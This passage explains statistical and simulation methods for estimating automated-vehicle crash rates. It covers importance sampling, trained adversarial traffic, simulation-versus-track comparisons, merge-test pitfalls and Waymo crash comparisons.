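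1. Describe each case with a few numbers, such as a gap and two speeds. Use recorded traffic to estimate how often each combination occurs. Call this distribution $f(x)$.
2. Choose another distribution, $f^*(x)$, in which the hard cases are more common.
3. Draw $n$ cases from $f^*(x)$ and run them.
4. Give each failure the weight $f(x)/f^*(x)$, which is how common the case is in traffic divided by how common it is in the test set. A pass counts as zero.
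5. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by the number of runs.

As a formula, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{f^*(x_i)}$$

where $I(x_i)$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 if it doesn't.

In the example of System A, tight cases make up 0.1% of traffic and 50% of the test set, so each tight failure has a weight of 0.002 and each ordinary failure has a weight of 1.998. Suppose the tester runs 5,000 cases of each kind and 500 of the tight ones fail. The weights of those 500 failures add up to 1. A single ordinary failure adds 1.998, as much as 999 tight failures. After dividing by 10,000 runs, the estimate is 0.01% if no ordinary run fails and 0.03% if one does. The true rate is 0.02%. Even with 10,000 runs, the estimate depends heavily on whether any ordinary run fails, and there is a 61% chance that none will.

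Importance sampling saves runs only if the tester knows roughly which cases the system fails in. To get within 20% of System A's true rate with 80% confidence, a tester who draws cases as they occur in traffic needs about 205,000 runs. Making half the cases tight doesn't reduce that number, because half of System A's failures in traffic come from ordinary lane changes, and the test set now contains fewer of those. If the system failed only in tight cases, about 780 runs with this mix would be enough, compared with 410,000 without importance sampling.

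In theory, the best test set would contain only failures, in proportion to how common each one is. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, and one run would give that rate exactly. But the tester would need to know the failure rate already to build such a set.

### The original lane-change study

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to cut-ins, so its results don't show how well a car chooses a gap for its own lane change.

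The data came from a project in Ann Arbor, Michigan, that recorded everyday driving for more than two years. Cameras in 98 cars captured 403,581 lane changes by other vehicles. Zhao and colleagues kept the 173,692 in which the gap was closing, about one for every 7.6 miles driven. They described each by the other vehicle's speed, the distance to it and the time to collision at the moment it crossed the lane marking. They fitted one smooth curve to the distances and another to the times to collision to generate new cut-ins, including closer ones than the cameras had recorded.

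The car under test was a computer model with adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking. The emergency braking approximated that of a 2011 Volvo V60. To find a good distribution for the test cases, the researchers simulated a batch of cut-ins, shifted the distribution towards those that had led to the event of interest, and repeated the process.

The best shift depended on that event. For *conflicts*, in which the ego vehicle came too close to the other vehicle, the search made short distances more common. For crashes, it made short times to collision more common, because the emergency braking responded to time to collision. A test set designed to measure one kind of failure can therefore be inefficient for measuring another.

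The table compares the distances needed to get within 20% of each rate with 80% confidence.

| Event | Ordinary driving | Importance sampling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 miles | 16.4 miles | 2,770 times |
| Crash | 47.1 million miles | 4,020 miles | 11,700 times |
| Moderate or worse injury | 47.0 million miles | 2,530 miles | 18,600 times |

Much of this saving comes from leaving out the driving between lane changes, not from importance sampling. Each simulated lane change covered about 0.045 miles, while a real car drove 7.6 miles for each one it met. For conflicts, importance sampling reduced the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of only 16. If the crash simulations were about as long, it reduced the number of runs for crashes by a factor of about 70. That is still a large saving, but someone who already tests isolated lane changes wouldn't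 cut their work by the full factor of 11,700.

### Background traffic trained to cause rare encounters

A single cut-in needs only three numbers, but a whole drive involves many vehicles that can each do something different every fraction of a second. The weight of a drive is then a product over all the time steps:

$$W = \prod_{k} \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

Here $s_k$ is the traffic situation at step $k$ and $u_k$ is what the other vehicles do. $P$ is the probability of $u_k$ in normal traffic, and $q$ is its probability in the test.

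Small changes in probability multiply at each step, so if a test made every action 5% more or less likely, the weight after 100 steps could be anywhere from 1/131 to 131. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* by changing the traffic only at dangerous moments.

In their simulation, the other vehicles normally behave like recorded human drivers. At a dangerous moment, the simulator picks the vehicle most likely to cause a crash, and a neural network sets the probability that it makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. Suppose a driver would cut in at that moment once in 10,000 times and the network raises this to once in 10. If the vehicle cuts in, the run's weight is multiplied by 1/1,000. Steps where the network doesn't change the probabilities leave the weight unchanged.

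The network learned by trial and error. Its reward penalised crashes that carried large weights, because large weights make the estimate unstable. Ordinary training failed because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, so Feng and colleagues deleted the uneventful moments from the training data, which is why the paper's title calls the learning "dense". For 400 m drives on a two-lane motorway, they deleted 99.8% of the time steps.

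On those drives, the method needed 91,000 tests on average to measure the crash rate to within 30%, compared with 190 million tests in normal simulated traffic. The car crashed in about one in 310 of the method's tests, but only one in 6.3 million in normal simulated traffic, so the unweighted figure would overestimate the crash rate by a factor of about 20,000. After weighting, the crash rates from the two methods agreed within the precision of the test, both in total and for each type of crash.

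| Setting | Tests with normal traffic | Tests with trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 400 m drives, two-lane motorway | 190 million | 91,000 |
| 25 km drives, three-lane motorway | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car, motorway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

The last two rows come from tests in which a real car running Autoware drove among virtual vehicles on an otherwise empty track. A physical test programme becomes affordable at this scale, but the 25 million and 21 million are calculated, and nobody could check them by driving.

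Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased because, on average, the trained traffic gives the same crash rate as their normal simulated traffic. If that rate differs from the rate on a real road, the estimate will be wrong by the same amount, and running more tests won't correct it.

### One system, two kinds of result

Several of the same researchers have since extended the method and compared it with fixed tests. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used both to test Autoware in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*.

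The fixed tests covered 14 skills, with 33 to 99 cases for each and three runs of each case. Autoware had no collisions in 36 cut-ins. It collided in 7% of tests where it merged into a roundabout, 46% of tests where another vehicle merged into the roundabout in front of it, and 79% of tests where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. The average over the 14 skills is about 21%, but this is not an estimate of the crash rate in traffic, because the researchers deliberately drew more cases from the riskiest part of the range and, in the cut-in test, left out cases that required little or no response.

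Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town among vehicles that sometimes made dangerous moves. The weighted estimate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, or one every 332 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash about once every 333,000 miles, so Autoware's rate was about 1,000 times as high. Official records miss many minor crashes, and Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that would roughly double the reported US rate. With the same correction to the Michigan rate, Autoware's would still be about 500 times as high.

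The laps also exposed a fault that would be hard to find with a fixed list of cases. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at one particular relative position, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

The same team's *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) explains why the fixed tests don't produce a crash rate. They are meant to certify a skill, on the assumption that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. The isolated collisions of Apollo and Transfuser are a reason to doubt that assumption. A weighted estimate doesn't need it, because the cases are drawn at random across the whole range, but it does need accurate frequencies for those cases.

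### Where the frequencies come from

Traffic recordings are the usual source. Besides the Ann Arbor data, researchers have used recordings of about 110,000 vehicles on German motorways, from which de Gelder and Op den Camp took their cut-ins. Liu and colleagues took 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public collection of recorded traffic. Samples of this size are enough to show what an ordinary cut-in looks like.

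The recordings contain very few of the extreme cases that lead to crashes, however, and the German data contain none. The tester has to extend a curve beyond the observations, and curves that fit ordinary traffic equally well can give different probabilities for the extremes. Zhao and colleagues found that two curves, an exponential and a Pareto distribution, fitted their times to collision almost equally well, and they chose the exponential because it was simpler.

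An invented example shows how much the choice of curve can matter. The curves describe the inverse of the time to collision (TTC), so higher values mean greater danger. Suppose the average is 0.1 per second, which corresponds to a TTC of 10 s. With an exponential curve, one cut-in in 22,000 has a TTC below 1 s. With a Pareto curve that has the same average and only a slightly heavier tail, one in 1,760 does. If those cut-ins cause most of the crashes, the estimated crash rate differs about twelvefold between the two curves, and more simulation can't determine which curve is right.

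Liu and colleagues dealt with the missing extremes by adding human error to their simulated traffic. At each step, every simulated driver has a small chance of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They adjusted the probabilities of different errors until the simulated crash types matched official statistics. They assumed that doubling an error's probability doubles the crashes it causes, which holds only for small changes, so they adjusted the probabilities in several rounds.

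The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan records. The researchers had tuned the simulated drivers' errors using crash data, so the match is less impressive than it looks. Crash records also leave out the errors that other drivers corrected in time. If drivers made twice as many errors but were twice as good at recovering from them, the crash rate could be the same. A driving system that recovers badly would crash more often in that traffic.

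*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) criticizes rare-event simulations more broadly for commonly relying on simplified random models, which can make the traffic less realistic. For example, Zhao and colleagues assumed that the other vehicle kept a constant speed, and that distance and time to collision were unrelated among vehicles going at the same speed.

Frequencies that suit one test can also be wrong for another. The Ann Arbor data show which gaps human drivers choose when they pull in ahead of someone, which is the right information for a cut-in test, where the other driver is human. When the ego vehicle changes lanes, it chooses the gap itself, and a bold system will enter more tight gaps than a cautious one on the same road. The tester therefore needs to know which gaps are available in traffic, including those that human drivers turned down, and must let the system choose among them.

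An error in a frequency causes an error in the estimate. If 1 lane change in 500 is tight, instead of 1 in 1,000, System A's failure rate rises from 0.02% to 0.03% without any change in how it drives.

### Failures that the test never draws

Importance sampling works only if every case that could cause a failure has some chance of being sampled. A case that can't be sampled is left out of the estimate, and nothing in the results shows that it is missing.

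Zhao and colleagues left out the 57% of recorded lane changes in which the gap wasn't closing. This is reasonable if the other vehicle keeps its speed, but a driver who pulls in at the same speed and then brakes hard can cause a crash. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the movement of other vehicles, but not the weather. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of everything around it, so their estimate of one crash per 332 miles excludes crashes caused by failing to detect something.

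A program that searches for failures can also miss whole groups of them. Warner and colleagues' program that caused a collision in 94.6% of runs tended to repeat one pattern of errors. The program with the 3.1% rate found more varied collisions, and the perception errors behind them were much more likely to occur. Its nine collisions could be more useful for estimating risk than the hundreds from the other program.

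Warner and colleagues also note that researchers had previously demonstrated such search methods almost entirely on simple driving models. One such model collided in 40.1% of randomly drawn runs, while the commercial truck system had no collisions in 2,000. The efficiency gains reported for simple models may not carry over to a system whose failures are much harder to find.

### When a few runs decide the estimate

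The weights can make the result unreliable even when the frequencies are right and every failure has a chance to appear. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) describes how this happens when the test distribution matches the real failures poorly. If a car fails both when a vehicle cuts in very close and when one cuts in far ahead and brakes, a single broad distribution may draw most of its cases from the harmless region in between. The few failures it finds can have very different weights. To address this, the paper uses a neural network to transform the cases into a form where such separate groups are easier to sample.

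The problem gets worse as the number of variables grows. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, 2025) combines several simpler distributions, each of which can cover a different group of failures. Its demonstrations include one on a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground.

Causing more crashes in testing doesn't necessarily make the estimated crash rate more accurate. In one version of their training, Feng and colleagues let the network learn from the traffic it was generating at the time. The network caused more and more crashes as training went on, but the weighted crash rate came out too low. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed set of behaviours, and checked the result against 234 million tests in normal simulated traffic.

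This check becomes impractical as systems get safer, because normal simulated traffic produces too few crashes to compare. A tester can still report how much of the estimate comes from the failure with the largest weight. For System A, one ordinary failure in 10,000 runs would account for two-thirds of the estimated rate, even though 500 other runs also failed.

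## How tests differ from real traffic

Weighting corrects for how often each test case occurs in traffic, but not for a case that would have gone differently outside the test. On a real road, the approaching driver might have braked, or the car's radar might have missed the other vehicle.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish *false confidence* from *false alarms*. False confidence arises when the simulator is easier than real driving, so a car can pass in simulation and fail on the road. False alarms arise when the simulator is harder, and engineers spend time on faults that exist only in simulation. Of the 235 studies in their review, only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only 8 reported how often a car passed or failed, or how often a driver had to take over. There is much more evidence about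 how realistic simulated images look than about how often a simulated test result would match the result on a road.

### What the arriving vehicle does

Suppose Apollo starts its merge 17.3 m from the merge point at 10 m/s, as before, but with a rear gap of only 60 m. It decides to go, reaches the merge point after 1.6 s at 11.7 m/s and keeps accelerating at 2 m/s². The road ahead is clear. The arriving vehicle starts at 80 km/h. If it holds that speed, it is about 20 m behind the 4.5 m long ego vehicle at the moment of the merge.

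| What the arriving vehicle does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Brakes at 2 m/s² once the ego vehicle reaches the merge point | No collision, and the gap never falls below about 6 m |
| Ignores the ego vehicle and holds 80 km/h | Hits it 2.5 s after the merge, at a closing speed of 5.6 m/s |
| Accelerates at 1 m/s² from the start to close the gap | Hits it 1.7 s after the merge, at a closing speed of 10.5 m/s |

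The ego vehicle drives identically in all three runs. Its rear gap is far below the critical value of 95.1 m, so the outcome depends on the other driver. A checker that looks only for collisions would pass the first run and fail the other two.

Testers can control the other driver in several ways. One is a *scripted path*, which fixes the arriving vehicle's movement in advance. A scripted vehicle that should give way will drive straight into the ego vehicle, so Li and colleagues would use scripts only where the ego vehicle has to yield.

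Vehicles scripted to hold a constant speed are awkward in merge tests because the drivers' duties change partway through the merge. Once the ego vehicle is properly established in the lane, the driver behind has to keep a safe distance. If the ego vehicle merges with plenty of room and then stops behind a stationary vehicle, a scripted vehicle arriving from behind will hit it however good the merge was. The tester has to end the run before the collision or let the arriving vehicle start reacting.

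*Replaying a recording* makes the other vehicle follow a path that a real driver chose in response to a different ego vehicle. *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) reconstructed a recorded cut-in in simulation, with Apollo driving the ego vehicle. The two vehicles were 7 m apart when the cut-in began in the recording, but about 36 m apart in the simulation, because Apollo slowed down when it detected the other car. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the United Nations cut-in rule would excuse a collision at 7 m but not at 36 m, so the reconstruction had turned a severe cut-in into a mild one.

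In a merge test that replays recorded traffic, the driving system may join the road more slowly than the recorded driver did, and the replayed vehicle behind it won't slow down. If they collide, the cause may be the replay rather than a poor merge.

A *reactive model* avoids both problems by letting the other vehicle respond. However, Li and colleagues think it is as hard to design a model that is demanding but still leaves the ego vehicle a safe way through as it is to design a safe driving system. For example, when they reviewed 104 collisions between end-to-end systems and the Carla simulator's reactive traffic in ordinary driving, they found that the background vehicles had caused 25.

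### How realistic simulated drivers are in merges

*Beyond RMSE* (2022) lists three of the things human drivers do in a merge that a simple reactive model leaves out. The vehicle that is ahead as the two lanes converge tends to go first. Drivers on the main road sometimes move over to let someone in, which the paper calls a courtesy lane change. They also change lanes to avoid getting stuck behind a slower vehicle. As far as its authors knew, nobody had explicitly checked whether traffic models learned from data reproduced any of these behaviours.

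The usual way to score such models is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which measures how far the predicted positions are from the real ones. A model can score well without behaving like a human driver. Suppose 10% of drivers on the main road move over by a full lane of 3.5 m and the rest stay where they are. A model in which nobody moves over has a sideways RMSE of 1.11 m. A model in which everybody drifts 0.35 m sideways has an RMSE of 1.05 m. The second model scores better, although no real driver behaved that way and the ego vehicle never gets an empty lane to merge into.

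*A simulation platform calibration method for automated vehicle evaluation* (2025) uses measures more relevant to merging. It compares simulated and real traffic by average time headway, the average distance vehicles cover while changing lanes, and the number of cut-ins the ego vehicle experiences. But average headway can hide whether any gaps are long enough to merge into. If headways alternate between 1 s and 3 s, the average is 2 s, the same as in traffic with a vehicle every 2 s. A car that needs a 2.5 s gap can merge only into the first stream.

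A useful check on a traffic model for merge tests would compare how often simulated and real drivers yield, move over or close the gap when a car on the slip road is in a given position. Simulated drivers that yield too readily make an aggressive driving system look safe, while ones that never yield make a system that relies on ordinary courtesy look worse than it is.

### Collisions that weren't the car's fault

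Earlier examples showed that test generators can produce collisions for which other vehicles are responsible. In the reviews that Li and colleagues cite, the share of such collisions varies widely between tools:

| How the tool controls other vehicles | Collisions | Caused by other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed from random positions | 1,109 | All |
| AV-Fuzzer: responds to the ego vehicle | 192 | 151 (79%) |
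| Trained by trial and error to cause trouble | 256 to 290 per set | 5.9% to 36.7% |
| DriveFuzz: follows set paths | 31 | 10 (32%) |

AV-Fuzzer's unreviewed count would overstate the driving system's own failures by a factor of nearly five. The ranking of two systems could also be wrong if one faced more reckless drivers than the other.

However, a self-driving car may be able to avoid a collision even when another vehicle is responsible for it. If another car cuts in carelessly but leaves 40 m, the driving system should still brake, and regulators require it to. Some of the 151 AV-Fuzzer collisions may therefore have been failures by both vehicles. Instead of discarding them all, reviewers could sort them by who caused the collision and then by whether the self-driving car could have prevented it.

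This sorting takes a lot of work when people do it by watching recordings. Some researchers have used large language models to assign responsibility, but Li and colleagues note that the models' answers can differ from the judgements of human reviewers.

Another tool, DoppelTest, runs the driving system under test in every vehicle and starts each one from a standstill, so no vehicle begins in a position where it can't avoid a collision. It produced 52 collisions in 330 scenarios. But many differed only in details that didn't affect the ego vehicle's driving, such as an extra vehicle elsewhere. Li and colleagues report only four distinct cases among the 52, so a high collision count can come from a few faults.

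### Merging safely by luck

The opposite error is to give a careless car credit for a merge that it would have survived anyway. The earlier example, with two vehicles at the same constant speed, is a special case of a formula that Li and colleagues give for any two constant speeds. The vehicles can collide near the merge point only if both are within a distance $d$ of it at the same time, which requires

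$$\left|\frac{x_e}{v_e}-\frac{x_a}{v_a}\right| \le \frac{d}{v_e}+\frac{d}{v_a}$$

The left side is the difference between their arrival times. The right side is the largest difference at which they can still collide.

Suppose both vehicles travel at 20 m/s and $d$ is 5 m. The right side is then 0.5 s, so a collision is possible only if the ego vehicle arrives within half a second before or after the other vehicle. If one vehicle passes every 10 s, a driving system that ignores traffic on the main road has a 10% chance of a collision each time it merges. It would complete ten merges in a row without a collision about 35% of the time.

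| Traffic on the main road | Chance that a careless merge succeeds | Chance of ten successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle every 20 s | 95% | 60% |
| One vehicle every 10 s | 90% | 35% |
| One vehicle every 5 s | 80% | 11% |
| One vehicle every 2 s | 50% | 0.1% |

More traffic makes careless driving easier to detect if the vehicles keep their speed. But in practice, dense traffic often slows down, and Li and colleagues point out that this can reduce the danger.

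The formula doesn't cover what happens after both vehicles have passed the merge point. If the arriving vehicle is faster and ignores the ego vehicle, it will hit the ego vehicle from behind. If it reacts, it will brake and prevent the collision, so reactive traffic can let more careless merges pass the test.

A car that slows down on every slip road would pass some test cases without detecting the other vehicle, even if every case requires the ego vehicle to change speed, as Li and colleagues recommend. A tester can check for this by repeating the run without the other vehicle. If the ego vehicle slows down or waits in exactly the same way, its pass is little evidence of how it judges gaps.

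### Two verdicts on the same four systems

The Carla Leaderboard is a public benchmark in which driving systems follow routes through simulated towns. Li and colleagues used it to evaluate InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, the four end-to-end systems they had also tested on the critical cases.

A Leaderboard route is typically around 1 km long. The simulator places 100 to 200 background vehicles at random, all starting from a standstill, and triggers special events at set points. There are ten types of event, taken from the 37 crash scenarios of Najm and colleagues. The score for a route is

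$$S = R \times \prod_i p_i^{\,n_i}$$

where $R$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes, $n_i$ is the number of incidents of type $i$ and $p_i$ is the penalty for each one. The penalty for a collision is 0.5 with a pedestrian, 0.6 with a vehicle and 0.65 with a fixed object. Ignoring a red light has a penalty of 0.7, and ignoring a stop sign 0.8. A car that completes 90% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 90 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 37.8.

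These are the average scores on four sets of routes:

| System | Town05 Long | Longest6 | NEAT | Langauto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 57.6 | 55.8 | 79.5 | 76.9 |
| Transfuser | 49.1 | 51.2 | 76.1 | 73.7 |
| MILE | 10.0 | 19.3 | 65.9 | 57.0 |
| LMDrive | 27.1 | 19.5 | 41.5 | 31.3 |

MILE and LMDrive have almost the same score on Longest6, but for opposite reasons. MILE completed 91% of the distance and lost most of its points to collisions and traffic violations. LMDrive had few incidents but completed only 24% of the distance. A buyer or regulator can't tell from the score alone which of these problems a system has.

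The two methods gave very different results for merges. The Leaderboard recorded no merging collisions for InterFuser, Transfuser or LMDrive, and only one for MILE. In the critical cases, all four had merging collisions. None of the Leaderboard's ten event types is a merge, so a car there faces a difficult merge only if a background vehicle arrives at the wrong moment. This is rare in light traffic, as the luck calculation above shows.

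Lane-change problems showed up more on the Leaderboard. Transfuser never changed lanes in the critical cases because it started too close to a stationary vehicle, but on the Leaderboard it caused 14 collisions while changing lanes, compared with 8 for InterFuser and 5 for MILE. MILE had failed to change lanes on an empty road in the extra tests, but its lane-change collisions on the Leaderboard mean that failure may not extend to every route.

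The Leaderboard also showed faults in everyday driving. Transfuser ran into a vehicle it was following 15 times on the 36 Longest6 routes. InterFuser ran out of time on 12 of them, mainly because it stopped for red lights in the middle of the road instead of at the junction entrance and had to wait through several light changes. The critical cases couldn't reveal either problem because they don't test ordinary following or a steady red light.

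Some Leaderboard events may make a collision unavoidable. In one, a cyclist waits at the roadside and starts crossing at 10 m/s when the car is within about 13 m plus its sideways distance from the edge. The cyclist never reacts to the car and can ride into its side. MILE collided in 16 of 33 such events on the NEAT routes. The score penalises these collisions like any others, and also penalises a car when a background vehicle runs into it.

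Transfuser came second on all four sets of routes despite causing the most collisions in ordinary traffic, so the Leaderboard ranking is a poor guide to safety. The critical cases show which gap a system misjudged and whether it had a safe alternative, but they don't provide a better overall ranking because they leave out most everyday driving.

### The same cut-in in simulation and on a track

A direct way to measure the gap between simulation and reality is to run the same case in both. In *Consumer Safety Confidence Framework*, Leggett and Calcroft describe such a comparison by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation. No car with an automated lane keeping system was on sale to the public, so the researchers used a 2021 Toyota C-HR with adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking. The company that supplied the car's radar, camera and brakes built the simulated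 version.

In the cut-ins, the Toyota drove at 60 km/h and a soft dummy car on a remote-controlled platform moved into its lane at 20 to 50 km/h. The researchers also tested *cut-outs*, in which the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary one. The table uses the researchers' labels. The +1.0 s cut-ins were the harder set.

| Test | In simulation | On the track |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins, +1.0 s | The car generally avoided a collision with gentle braking | The car often failed to brake, and the driver had to intervene |
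| Cut-ins, +2.0 s | The car avoided a collision | The car generally avoided a collision |
| Cut-outs | The car avoided a collision, braking harder and stopping in a shorter distance | The car generally avoided a collision |

Someone who saw only the simulation would have wrongly concluded that the car could handle the +1.0 s cut-ins comfortably.

Leggett and Calcroft suggest that the simulated radar had ideal conditions, while the real one had to recognise the side of a car moving across its path. The dummy may also have contributed to the result, because its front and rear are certified to match a small car's radar reflections but its side is not. The Toyota might have done better with a real car in front of it, so the track result could itself be a false alarm. Like a simulation, a track test uses a model of traffic, though a more physical one.

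The platform also had difficulty moving sideways faster than 1.5 m/s, so the track tests couldn't reliably reproduce the quickest cut-ins, which leave a driving system the least time to react.

Results also varied somewhat between test tracks. In Thatcham's tests, one cut-out appeared to be beyond the Toyota's limit, but the car avoided a collision in the same case at two other sites. The sites used different lead vehicles, which steered differently. Someone comparing one simulated run with one track run could easily mistake this kind of variation for an error in the simulator.

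#### Braking, position and timing

The simulated Toyota braked at up to about 11 m/s² in the cut-outs, harder than most family cars can on dry asphalt. At that rate, it would stop from 60 km/h in 12.6 m, compared with 15.4 m at 9 m/s². That difference of nearly 3 m can be enough to cause or avoid a collision with the vehicle in front. In a merge, a simulation that overstates braking this way would underestimate the front gap the car needs.

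*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) recorded track tests of an Apollo car with a pedestrian, then simulated each recorded case five times. The paths overlapped considerably, but the simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator didn't model a slight uphill slope accurately. Apollo also would not start from the real car's position, so the researchers had to move the simulated car slightly. Other possible causes of the differences were satellite positioning errors, sparser simulated laser data and the use of different computers to run the software.

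Small differences like these matter most when the car is close to changing its decision. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a slight timing error can reverse a test result when the car is near the point where it would brake, while a visible improvement in image quality may not change how the car drives. On the slip road, Apollo switched from waiting to going somewhere between 100 m and 105 m. A timing error of 0.1 s shifts the position of a car travelling at 80 km/h by 2.2 m, nearly half of that range.

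#### What the sensors detect

The perception gap varies with light and weather. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes an experiment that ran an object detector on a real proving ground and in two simulators, in four kinds of weather. The results differed more at night and in rain than by day. A simulator checked only in daylight may therefore be least reliable in the conditions that testers would most like to avoid on a real road.

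Detection errors can also change the car's path. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) rebuilds recorded scenes from many soft, coloured blobs. It measures how far position drifted in a cut-in, with and without the perception software running on the simulated sensor data.

| Drift in the cut-in | Without perception on simulated sensor data | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways, median | 0.02 m | 0.29 m |
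| Sideways, 90th percentile | 0.04 m | 0.99 m |
| Along the road, median | 3.19 m | 0.90 m |
| Along the road, 90th percentile | 3.20 m | 5.36 m |

Running the perception software made the drift much more variable. The median drift along the road fell, but the largest errors grew. A sideways drift of 0.99 m exceeds the 0.85 m gap between a centred car and its lane marking in the earlier examples, so it could change whether a tester counts a vehicle as having entered the lane.

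None of these comparisons tests a merge in which the car chooses its own gap. To choose a gap, the car must measure the speed of a distant vehicle behind it, and a 10% error in that speed changes the required rear gap by about 13 m. A simulator that gives the driving system the exact speed leaves out this error.

#### What a paired test should report

Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks that run matching cases in simulation and in reality, and report every combination of pass and fail. An invented set of 100 cases shows why overall pass rates aren't enough:

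| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 80 | 5 |
| Fails in simulation | 10 | 5 |

The simulator missed half of the car's ten failures on the track, and two-thirds of the failures it reported were false alarms. Comparing only the pass rates, 85% in simulation and 90% on the track, hides these errors and makes the simulator look accurate and slightly strict. Running the simulation more often would measure the 85% more precisely without correcting either error.

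Such a benchmark should also separate routine cases from cases near a boundary. If 90 of the 100 cases were easy merges that any system would pass, the agreement would mostly reflect the choice of cases.

### What a catalogue of merges leaves out

Even a perfect simulator can run only the cases that someone gives it. The basic merge test varies four numbers: the ego vehicle's distance, its speed and the two gaps. Ten values for each give 10,000 cases. Varying the front vehicle's speed, the arriving vehicle's braking, the slope and the road's grip in the same way raises the total to 100 million. At 12 minutes per run, the average for Transfuser in an earlier example, one computer would need about 2,300 years to run them all.

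The worst-case reasoning described earlier removes many of these cases, but some variables have no single worst value. An arriving driver who brakes and then changes their mind may cause more trouble than one who never brakes, depending on the timing. The reasoning also works only if the driving system is rational, and five of the eight systems that Li and colleagues tested were not.

Combinatorial testing, which some of the methods in their review use, reduces the number of tests by covering every pair of values from different variables at least once, rather than every full combination. With eight variables and ten values each, this takes at least 100 cases but fewer than 200. The cases would include a wet road with a short rear gap, but they could easily miss a fault that appears only when the road is also downhill.

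Tests also cover a limited range of road layouts. Carla's ten built-in maps contain only two roundabouts, so a tester who picks routes at random will rarely test one, and will never test a layout that the maps don't include. Li and colleagues prefer to list the types of road and then choose cases for each. This guarantees that every listed type is tested, but someone still has to think of the types to list.

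Their own catalogue covers only the nominal conditions described earlier, which also exclude burst tyres and brake failures. On a real slip road, several departures from those conditions can occur together. A construction site may shorten the acceleration lane and cover the markings, and a driver confused by the layout may then stop unexpectedly. A catalogue could include each of these separately without anyone having tested the combination.

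#### Whether finding faults is enough

Supporters of scenario testing can reply that it is meant to find faults, and that nobody should treat a list of passes as proof of safety. This answers much of the criticism well. A tester doesn't need realistic frequencies or a complete catalogue of scenarios to show that Apollo pulls out in front of a car at a rear gap of 90 m, and the developers can fix that fault however often it would occur.

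The reply doesn't cover every gap, though. A simulator with ideal radar won't reveal the faults that a real radar would cause, as the Toyota's cut-ins showed. Unfair cases also slow down fault-finding, because engineers must sort through collisions they can't do anything about.

An approval authority has to decide whether to let a car onto the road, and under current regulations, passing a set of tests is part of that decision. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that finding failures, comparing two versions of a system, assigning a pass or fail and estimating risk all require different evidence. A test set that is excellent for finding failures may be weak for the other three purposes.

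The number of faults found also doesn't show how many remain. When Li and colleagues compared two methods, the critical cases found merging collisions that the Leaderboard missed in three of the four systems, and the Leaderboard found lane-change collisions by Transfuser that the critical cases couldn't have produced. If both methods had found nearly the same faults, that would have been some evidence that few were left. Since they didn't, a third method would probably find more.

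## What records from public roads show

On public roads, other drivers, roadworks and the weather create situations that no tester chose. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but not how far those vehicles drive. Only Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes detailed mileage, so it is the only company whose crash rate outsiders can compare with that of human drivers.

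### Lane-change crashes on city streets

The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles. It sorts crashes into eleven types and compares each with a human benchmark based on police reports and state mileage data. The type closest to merging and lane changes is the "lateral" crash, in which two vehicles make contact sideways.

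Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The human column gives the number of crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes on city streets | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral, with an injury | 12 | 68 | 82% | 69% to 91% |
| Lateral, with an airbag deployed | 3 | 23 | 87% | 62% to 97% |
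| Front-to-rear, with an injury | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36% to 58% |
| Intersection, with an injury | 15 | 404 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| All types, with an injury | about 182 | about 1,023 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The ranges allow for chance variation in Waymo's count but treat the human figure as exact. Waymo had one lateral injury crash every 23 million miles, compared with one every 4 million for human drivers. Lateral crashes make up about 7% of injury crashes for both, so Waymo's advantage in lateral crashes is about the same as its average across all injury crashes. The advantage is much larger at intersections and smaller in front-to-rear crashes.

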